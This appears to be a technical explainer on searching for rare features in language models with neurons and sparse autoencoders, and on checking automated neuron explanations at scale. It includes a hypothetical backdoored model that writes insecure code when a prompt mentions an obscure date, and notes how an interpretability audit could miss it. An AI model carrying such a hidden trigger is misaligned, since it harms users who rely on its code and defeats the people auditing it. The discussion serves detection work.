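# Automated search for rare features in neural networks and checking neuron explanations at scale

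## Neurons, features and what makes a feature rare

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what the internal parts of a trained neural network do. A network learns its behaviour from data, so nobody decides beforehand what each part is for. Researchers have to find out afterwards, mostly by watching which inputs make a part respond. They used to do this by hand, but current networks have far too many parts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Meta, has 458,752 of the units called neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used another AI model to describe every one of them.

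Describing part of a network by the inputs that trigger it requires examples of those inputs. Some features are so rare that a sample of several million words may not contain a single instance. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), compared these rare features to dark matter because they may be the vast majority of what a network represents, yet each is so uncommon that they are nearly invisible. Olah also thought their rarity made them less important. That is reasonable if the aim is to account for average text, but less so if a developer wants to rule out a behaviour that appears only on unusual inputs.

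### From text to a neuron's activation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the Llama model. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its own output to it, so the vector at any depth is a running sum, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

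$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector and $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer $i$. This running sum is the residual stream. The model computes its prediction of the next token from the stream's final value.

The neurons are in the MLP block. A neuron takes the residual stream at one position as its input and computes a single number from it, its activation. The network then multiplies that number by the neuron's output vector, which stays the same whatever the input, and adds the result to the stream. With $h_k$ for the activation of neuron $k$ and $v_k$ for its output vector, the whole block comes to

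$$m = \sum_k h_k v_k$$

So each neuron can push the stream along only one line, and its activation sets how far. The same definition applies to inputs other than text, and *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) uses it for networks trained on protein sequences.

In older networks the activation was often a weighted sum of the inputs with negative values cut off at zero, so a neuron was either on or off. Most recent language models use gated neurons instead. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the common form, in which a neuron takes two readings of the stream $x$ and multiplies them:

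$$h = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. If the gate reading is 3 and the other reading is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the second reading is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the network subtracts the output vector instead of adding it. If the gate reading is −5, the activation is close to zero unless the second reading is very large. A gate reading just below zero gives a small negative Swish value, which flips the sign of the product, but the resulting activations are weak.

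A gated neuron therefore has a positive and a negative pole, which can respond to different things. Choi and colleagues collected separate examples for each. One neuron was strongly negative on passages about Portland, Puget Sound and the Strait of Juan de Fuca, and strongly positive on passages that mention the eastern Sierra or the east coast. This neuron's poles correspond to west and east, but the formula doesn't require them to be opposites. Counting poles separately doubles the number of descriptions, to 917,504 for the Llama model.

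### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, either in one neuron or in a direction across many neurons. (A direction is a particular weighted mixture of the numbers in a vector.) The property may be a word, a language, a person or a kind of programming error. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define a feature more strictly, as a unit of representation that cannot be split into simpler independent ones, and they allow for features that match no human concept. If such features exist, English sentences may be poorly suited to describing them.

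Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that fires on pictures of both cats and cars. The mixture is also visible in the weights. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split the weight vectors of randomly sampled neurons into separate directions. When they removed one direction, the neuron stopped responding to some inputs but still responded to others. Researchers disagree about how much this limits neurons as units of study. Arora and colleagues find that neurons are as compact a basis as learned features for tracing some behaviours.

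The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share them. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can give each feature one of these nearly perpendicular directions, but the features then interfere with each other. When a feature is present, it slightly changes the readings along every direction that isn't exactly perpendicular to its own.

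Whether superposition helps a network depends on how often features occur together. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, point out that superposition brings no gain unless features are mostly absent. If two features each occur independently on one token in ten thousand, they coincide on one token in a hundred million, so the network can let them overlap with almost no interference. On this account, rare features are the least likely to have their own neurons, which is a good part of why they are hard to find.

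### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the sharing. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. For an activation vector $x$, such as the residual stream at one position, it computes a much longer vector $z$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = Wz + b$$

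ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of $z$:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \lVert W_j \rVert$$

The penalty pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, so the SAE has to reconstruct each activation from a few latents out of a large dictionary. The factor $\lVert W_j \rVert$, the length of column $j$, stops the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns to compensate. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest entries.

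Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were above zero, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. A latent is dead if it never fires over a stated sample, here ten million tokens. Roughly 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

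Papers use the word "feature" differently. Templeton and colleagues use it for the latents, while Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "feature" for the number and "concept" for the property it tracks. The distinction matters because a latent is only a candidate for a property the network represents. The network can also represent a property for which the SAE has no latent, or for which it has several that work in combination. Templeton and colleagues note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

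### How rare is rare

The firing rate of a unit is the fraction of tokens (or of images, in a vision network) on which its activation exceeds a stated threshold. For SAE latents the threshold is often zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses this threshold and treats a latent as high-frequency if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Many latents are high-frequency, and in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue that they often reflect something real in the model. A gated neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so its firing rate is meaningful only once someone picks a threshold, and each pole needs a separate threshold.

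Most latents that people look at fire much less often. One latent in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such units, responds to references to neurons in the brain and fires on 0.033% of tokens, about one in three thousand. Another fired on 0.007% of the tokens in a sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each. That is about 220 of 3.1 million tokens, which is plenty for writing a description.

A feature is rare if it fires so seldom that ordinary samples contain few or no examples of it. Rarity therefore depends on the sample, and the useful quantity is the firing rate multiplied by the number of tokens. The rates below are rough, but they show the range.

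| Feature | Assumed firing rate | Expected firings in 3.1 million tokens | Expected firings in 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "the" | 1 in 25 | 126,000 | 40 million |
| One San Francisco neighbourhood | 1 in 10 million | 0.3 | 100 |
| One small coffee shop there | 1 in 1 billion | 0.003 | 1 |

The lower two rates are based on Anthropic's estimates. Olah reported that a dictionary of 13 million latents included some of the city's neighbourhoods. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary becomes more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency reaches roughly one over the number of working latents, which puts a neighbourhood at about one token in ten million. Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah guessed that there are at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, and so at least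 a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer.

Most features may be rare. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item is $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one, and Templeton and colleagues speculate that feature frequencies do too. If they do, half of all features are at most twice as common as the rarest. An earlier paper, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), used a nearly Zipfian distribution for its artificial data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that, for an isolated feature, the average training update to its direction shrinks in proportion to its firing rate, so the SAE learns the rarest features slowest.

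### Rare features, second jobs and dead units

A neuron's firing rate doesn't reliably show whether it responds to a rare feature. A polysemantic neuron might fire on 3% of tokens, nearly always dates, but also respond to a particular chemical that accounts for one token in fifty million. Anyone who looks for rare features only among neurons that seldom fire will miss the chemical. The neuron's top-activating examples, the inputs on which it fires most strongly, will reveal the chemical only if it activates the neuron more strongly than dates do. Choi and colleagues wrote their descriptions from top-activating examples, and they acknowledge that the behaviours they wanted to understand sometimes depended on weaker activations, which those descriptions might not cover.

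The opposite mistake is to assume that a latent represents a rare property because it seldom fires, when it actually represents a narrow part of a common one. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Each of the eleven can fire less often than the original did, even though San Francisco itself is no rarer.

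Dead units are harder to tell from rare ones, because a rare unit may also never fire on a finite sample. Suppose a latent fired every time the coffee shop came up and at no other time, once in a billion tokens. It would have about a 99% chance of not firing in ten million tokens, and the test that Templeton and colleagues used would have counted it as dead. They expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents, which suggests they thought most were faults in the SAE rather than rare features. Telling whether a particular latent is dead or rare requires more text or an input that makes it fire.

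### The usual pipeline

The standard way to describe a unit comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for every neuron in GPT-2. Researchers first run a large body of text through the network and keep the passages on which the unit fires most strongly. They then show these passages to an explainer, a language model that writes a short explanation such as "technical terms related to reinforcement learning". Finally, a judge, usually another language model, uses the explanation to predict where the unit will fire in new passages, and the explanation is scored by how well the predictions match the real activations. Choi and colleagues followed this method, giving the explainer 10 to 20 passages in each prompt. They drew part of their text from a web sample of ten billion tokens, in which the coffee shop would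 appear about ten times.

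## What a search and checking tool must achieve

Whether ten examples of the coffee shop are enough depends on what the explanations are for. Someone who wants a general picture of what a network represents can ignore the coffee shop, but a developer who wants to show that a model has no hidden reaction to a particular phrase has to account for that phrase, even if it is just as rare. The developer's job is much harder, and a tool built for it should come with five figures.

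| Requirement | Figure to report |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of features found, and the firing rate down to which that share holds |
| Accuracy | How often the unit fires on inputs that fit its explanation, and how often the inputs it fires on fit |
| Relevance | How much the model's output changes when someone alters the unit |
| Cost | Money and computing time per unit |
| Known error rate | Share of accepted explanations that are wrong, with a margin of uncertainty |

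The requirements compete. Reading more text improves coverage but costs more, and keeping only the best-scoring explanations improves accuracy but leaves more units unexplained.

### Why safety work wants a complete list

Machine learning research mostly measures average performance, such as the share of test questions a model gets right, but safety claims are often universal. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives the example "a model will never lie" and notes that such claims concern the worst case, including inputs unlike the training data. Nobody can try every input, so Olah suggests enumerating all of a model's features and asking which of them might lead to a lie. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and it works only if researchers first solve superposition and find a way to handle the large number of features.

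A single gap in the list can defeat the argument. Suppose someone has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions an obscure date, and the SAE has no latent for that trigger. An inspector who reads all 34 million explanations may find nothing suspicious, just as they would with a clean model. Although one good latent is enough to show that a model represents something, the inspector can't show that it doesn't without knowing what the SAE missed.

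Even a latent for the right property may fail to fire when the property is present, so an inactive latent does not prove that the property is absent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses absorption, in which a specialised latent carries a broader property. For instance, a latent for dishonesty might not fire on dishonest statements about money because a latent for financial fraud already carries that information.

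Two leading interpretability teams no longer make complete accounts of models their top priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at decomposing models fully, and now favours work likely to help safety within 18 months, such as monitoring models and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Investigators of a known incident start from the transcript in which the model misbehaved, so they can concentrate on the features active there.

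That doesn't help with behaviour nobody has triggered yet. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this point in reply to recent claims that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Interpretability was originally meant partly to anticipate problems before they appear in use, including in situations outside the training data.

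### Olah's dark matter argument

In the July 2024 note for Anthropic that made the dark matter comparison, Olah used San Francisco's coffee shops and street intersections to gauge how much the dictionaries of the time left out. If every such place has its own feature, the dictionary of 13 million latents was too small by a factor of at least a hundred, which implies at least 1.3 billion features. Olah saw a similar gap with people, since Claude could identify him but the dictionaries were far from having a latent for him. The model may also have features that fire only on one memorised passage.

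The gap looks much smaller on average text. If there were 1.3 billion features and their frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, a dictionary of the 13 million most common would contain 1% of the features but account for about 79% of all feature occurrences. Anyone reporting coverage therefore has to say whether the figure is a share of features or of occurrences.

Olah also thought that, barring significant breakthroughs, features rarer than some level may be effectively impossible to resolve. The note contains no estimate of that level. It would depend on how efficiently researchers can train dictionaries, since rarer concepts need larger dictionaries.

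The step from facts to features is the weakest part of the argument. A model that can answer questions about a coffee shop may not have a separate feature for it. It might instead combine features for coffee, the street and the shop's style. There would then be far fewer features than known facts, but anyone searching for the coffee shop would have to find the right combination. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* cites theory and experiments suggesting that the number of things a model can know grows with the square of its residual stream's width. The post's guess that Claude 3 Sonnet is close to a model with a width of about 8,200 gives a square of about 67 million. But the rule leaves out a constant factor, so we can't use it to tell whether 1.3 billion is too high.

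Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* rejects the premise that networks pack unrelated features together. It argues that when a network is short of neurons, each neuron covers a coarser concept, so one neuron might stand for many kinds of car. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, with about 2–4% not yet understood. If that is right, the list of units to explain is finite and known in advance, but the same 2–4% of the Llama model's 917,504 poles would still leave between 18,000 and 37,000 to understand.

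Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the weakest activation the auditor counts. An audit of neurons' main jobs can also miss rare ones. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, describes a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode.

None of these estimates measures coverage directly, because nobody has the full list of features in a real model. Researchers can measure coverage on artificial data, and the results so far are discouraging. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 SAE training runs on data generated from a known dictionary. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but they matched a low share of the features, and none recovered the whole dictionary. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence of coverage. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe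 a test with 128 artificial features, using a training method that aims latents at chosen firing frequencies. The method recovered every feature when the chosen frequencies covered the true ones, but only 3.9% of the features when they didn't. With a real model, nobody knows the true frequencies beforehand.

### How much text a rare feature requires

Suppose a feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next. The chance that it never fires in $N$ tokens is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

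$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing a feature at least once, a search must read about $3/p$ tokens, where $p$ is the fraction of tokens on which the feature fires. For a feature that fires once in a billion tokens, that is about 3 billion tokens.

One example isn't much to base an explanation on, so suppose the explainer needs 20. A sample of $20/p$ tokens contains 20 firings on average, but it has a 47% chance of containing fewer than 20. The number of firings closely follows a Poisson distribution, so a 95% chance of getting at least 20 requires about $28/p$ tokens.

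| Firing rate | Tokens for one example (95% chance) | Tokens for 20 examples (95% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 28 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 280 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 28 billion |

Turner, Jermyn and Batson had this problem in the same Anthropic update. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for their relevance to each of four concepts. They still got too little data on the Golden Gate Bridge, which is far better known than any coffee shop. By the formula above, their 20.5 million tokens would reliably contain 20 examples of something only if it occurs more than about once in 730,000 tokens.

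The same arithmetic limits claims that a unit never fires. If a unit does not fire on any of $N$ sampled tokens, its firing rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. A unit that does not fire in ten billion tokens could still have a rate of three in ten billion, so its trigger could appear up to 300 times in a trillion tokens processed by a deployed model. This bound holds only if the deployed model processes the same kind of text as the sample, and someone trying to set off a hidden behaviour will write something different.

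A complete list takes more text still, because every feature has to appear at least once. Ecologists have the same problem with unobserved species, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that people easily mistake unseen types for nonexistent ones. If ten million features each fire once per billion tokens on average, about 5%, or 500,000, would still be unseen after 3 billion tokens. A researcher would need about 19 billion tokens to be 95% sure of having seen them all.

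A sample can also give some idea of how much it has missed. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) sets out the Good–Turing estimate of coverage:

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once. If 100,000 recorded firings include 1,000 from features seen only once, estimated coverage is 99%, so about one future firing in a hundred should come from a feature not yet seen. This estimate measures the share of firings covered, not the share of features. It also relies on the tool recognising a new feature when one appears, so a feature with no latent is never counted.

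These calculations assume that firings are independent, but in real text they come in bursts. A review of the coffee shop may name it ten times, and the name may then not appear again for ten billion tokens. If every document that mentions the shop does so ten times, such documents are a tenth as frequent as the firings. The chance of having missed the feature after $3/p$ tokens is then 74%, rather than the 5% calculated for independent firings. At a firing rate of one in a billion tokens, a 95% chance of finding one document takes 30 billion tokens, and a 95% chance of finding 20 takes 280 billion.

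Twenty firings from two reviews are much weaker evidence than twenty firings from twenty documents. The explainer could mistake a detail of those two reviews, such as the street or complaints about coffee, for what the unit responds to. Copies of the same web page cause the same problem. A tool should therefore remove duplicates, count documents as well as firings, and show the explainer at most one passage per document where possible.

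Units can also depend on one another. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an SAE in which more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in ten thousand. Almost all of these responded to the same direction, and 95% of them fired on a single input. Counting each one as a separate rare feature would greatly overstate a tool's coverage.

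### Accuracy, relevance and cost

An explanation can be wrong in two ways. Turner, Jermyn and Batson define specificity as the chance that a concept is present when the unit fires, and sensitivity as the chance that the unit fires when the concept is present. A unit labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" that fires on every bridge has high sensitivity but low specificity. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* criticises this label for low specificity. The label comes from the latent's strongest activations, but most of the time the latent fires, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The post warns that such names may give a false sense of security.

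An explanation may also correctly describe the inputs that activate a unit but miss its effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the model's prediction, whether the text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, or about who wrote one of the Gospels. Choi and colleagues' system wrote a description of when this neuron fires that doesn't mention John, so anyone searching those descriptions for the source of the name would miss the neuron.

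The relevance of rare features is hard to measure because the usual measures are averages. According to testingthewaters's summary, Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. This is useful evidence about ordinary text, but a feature that matters once in a billion tokens could disappear without visibly changing the average loss. A test of such a feature's effect therefore has to use inputs on which it fires.

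One pass through the text records the activations of all units at once, but the work of explaining them grows with the number of units. An 8-billion-parameter model performs about 16 billion operations per token, so processing 28 billion tokens would take roughly two weeks on one processor running at 400 trillion operations a second. Computing ten million latents from a 4,096-number residual stream would add about five times as many operations. Explaining ten million units at one cent each would cost $100,000, and if an AI agent spent a dollar on experiments for each unit, the total would be $10 million. At that price, a tool would have to reserve its careful checks for a small share of units.

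### One per cent of ten million

An error rate of 1% across ten million explanations leaves 100,000 wrong ones, and nobody knows which they are. Many would do little harm. For example, someone browsing the catalogue loses very little if a latent labelled "Italian cities" also fires on Swiss ones. Errors that make a dangerous unit look harmless matter most, because people then have no reason to look at it again.

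False alarms are more numerous than misses but easier to correct. Suppose 100 of the ten million latents contribute to something dangerous, and a judge classifies them all with a 1% error rate each way. It correctly flags about 99 of the dangerous latents, but also flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand is right. Checking the flagged latents again, with the same error rate and independent errors, would cut the false alarms to about 1,000, and a third check would cut them to about 10. These later checks can't recover the dangerous latent that the judge missed, because they cover only flagged latents. Assuming independent errors is also probably too optimistic when the judges are all AI models, and Olah had doubts about relying on AI to audit AI at all.

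An average error rate also doesn't show where the errors are. The explainer has the fewest examples of rare units, so its explanations of them are probably the least reliable. If a team checks 300 explanations at random and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the overall error rate is below 1%. But if 5% of units are rare, only about 15 of those checks cover rare units, and 15 correct explanations are compatible with an error rate as high as 18%. To show that the rate for rare units is also below 1%, the team would have to check about 300 rare units and find no mistakes.

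## Choosing between neurons and learned features

A team that wants to find and check rare units first has to choose between examining the model's own neurons and training an SAE to examine its latents. The model has a fixed set of neurons, but a latent found in one SAE may have no close match in another SAE trained on the same model.

### What each choice offers

Neurons need no extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, contrast them with SAEs and other common tools, which need either a learned dictionary or labelled examples. Neurons also account for an MLP block's output exactly, whereas an SAE leaves part of the activation unexplained, and that part could contain a rare feature.

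A neuron also has a fixed layer and index within a trained model. The neuron that adds "John" is number 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so anyone with the weights can find it and repeat an experiment on it. Retraining the model from scratch would presumably produce different neurons, but a developer checking a deployed model only needs to know about that model.

The main advantage of latents is that they can separate features that share a neuron. For example, an SAE might have a latent that fires only for the rare chemical, so those few firings would no longer be lost among a neuron's responses to dates. An SAE on the residual stream can also pick up features from the attention blocks, which have no neurons in the sense used here.

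Some computations need only a few neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of neurons that work together, without specifying beforehand what they do. In one case, the researchers removed all MLP computation in six layers except for six neurons and four "always on" neurons, and this largely preserved the model's prediction. But many prompts remained unexplained. The method may have missed the right neurons, or the computations may not be concentrated in a few neurons.

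*Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why neurons and learned features might both work. It assumes that any one input contains only a few of the many possible concepts. The statistically best arrangement then gives each concept its own neuron, provided there are enough neurons and their activations can't be negative. With too few neurons, the best arrangement spreads concepts across them in a way that an SAE can undo. The theory doesn't fit current language models exactly, because their gated neurons can have negative activations. As a rough guide, it favours SAEs for rare features, because the 1.3 billion features implied by Olah's argument would far outnumber the neurons of any model discussed here.

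### The same data, different latents

If SAEs recovered a model's true list of features, the random seed that sets their initial weights wouldn't matter much. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, by training two SAEs that differed only in their seed. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

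Paulo and Belrose then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They called a latent shared if both directions were matched to the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 latents, 30% were shared.

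Adding more seeds only slowly reduced the share of latents that appeared in a single SAE. Across nine SAEs of the Pythia model, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. The latents that fired least often were unshared, although many other unshared latents fired more often than fully shared ones.

An unshared latent can still have a good explanation. One of them fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and fired on characters embedded in longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE might never have learned that the model distinguishes these citations.

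The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the reference, but most of their latents pointed in different directions from the reference's latents.

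| What differed between the SAEs | Model | Latents that match | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Pythia-160M | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Random seed | Llama 3 8B | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |
| 5 million tokens against 500 million | Gemma-2-2B | 2% | Ghosh and colleagues |
| 50 million tokens against 500 million | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | Ghosh and colleagues |

The Gemma figures are for an SAE that keeps only its largest entries. With the older design, which instead penalises the size of the entries, the match rose from 28% at 5 million tokens to 47% at 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicitly checking reproducibility whenever researchers treat an individual latent as something real in the model.

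In the most detailed study of seeds, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used smaller dictionaries.

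The 10%, called unstable latents, fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their explanations more often described bits of spelling or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents were still unstable.

The study doesn't show that unreproducible latents are unimportant when they represent rare features. A firing rate of 0.18% is about one token in 550, while the coffee shop appears once in a billion, and the damage from removing latents was again averaged over ordinary text.

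Unstable latents are not simply noise either. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space but divided it differently. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and another 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but any one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because an SAE can describe the same plane with many different sets of directions.

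### Larger dictionaries cut concepts differently

Even without randomness, researchers would still have to choose how many latents to train. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size yields a canonical set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into simpler ones).

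Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE dictionaries were complete by taking latents from a larger SAE and inserting them one at a time into a smaller SAE trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Some latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction because they carried information it lacked. Others made it worse because they duplicated information it already had, so they had to replace existing latents instead. New information kept appearing as the dictionary was repeatedly doubled from 768 latents to 12,288, so the smaller dictionaries were all incomplete.

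A larger dictionary can add features that a smaller one misses, but it can also represent the same features with different latents. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE might have nine latents, one for every combination, and use only one. SAE training rewards using few latents at a time, so it favours the nine combinations even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

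They found signs of this in real dictionaries by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled latents from smaller SAEs.

A dictionary can create rare units out of common features. Suppose blue things and square things each appear on one token in 10,000, independently of each other. Blue squares then appear on one token in 100 million. A large SAE could have a latent that fires only on blue squares, even though the model has no separate feature for them. A smaller SAE would describe the same tokens with two fairly common latents, so a search for rare units would find nothing there.

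### Claiming to have found "the" rare feature

If a team finds a latent that fires only on passages about the coffee shop, it has shown that a single direction picks out something the model's activations on those passages have in common. The model may still not treat the coffee shop as one thing, and another SAE may not have a latent for it.

A latent can have a good explanation without reflecting anything the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and explanations of the latents could still score highly. Hardly any of the latents reappeared when they retrained the SAEs with a different seed, so retraining can reveal a failure that reading explanations would miss.

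Retraining is least practical for latents that seldom reappear across runs, though these most need checking. If a latent reappears in 5% of runs, a team would have to train 59 more SAEs to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. Any single SAE would also have a 95% chance of lacking that latent, so its absence from one SAE is weak evidence that the network lacks the feature.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a way to build more reproducible dictionaries. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. But the latents that reappear most also tend to fire more often, so this procedure probably discards rare features first. A team searching for rare features should keep the latents it leaves out as candidates.

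A finding about a latent should include the model, layer, dictionary size, training data and seed, and how many other runs contained a matching latent. Others can then check a claim such as "latent 5,000 in this SAE fires on the coffee shop." Calling it "the model's coffee-shop feature" is a stronger claim that also needs evidence from outside the SAE, such as the effect of changing that direction in the model.

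### The return to neurons

These problems with SAEs are part of the reason for renewed interest in neurons. Arora and colleagues made a case for using neurons in January 2026. Two publications from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, then made a much broader case in October and November.

Cammarata estimated in 2026 that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. The OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two percentages come from different models and different tests. The 2023 project scored how accurately written explanations predicted activations, while the 2026 estimate comes from preliminary audits of what each pole is mainly for. The increase may be partly due to better tools and a less strict test.

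Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then comes to detect others, each related to something it already detects. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last of these patterns would call the neuron polysemantic, because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", but watching the neuron develop would show them how the patterns are related.

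The essay also revisits the early evidence for superposition, which came from the image network InceptionV1. When researchers first studied the network, they could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the network's design and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

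Recursive generalization and superposition suggest different ways to search for rare features. If superposition is right and networks put unrelated things in the same neuron wherever there is room, the coffee shop could share a neuron with anything, so a searcher has no reason to start with any particular neuron. If recursive generalization is right and neurons grow by adding related things, the coffee shop is more likely to have been added to a neuron for coffee or for San Francisco. The searcher could then start with a few hundred neurons instead of several hundred thousand. Even so, the step from "iy" to "do it yourself" would be hard to guess in advance.

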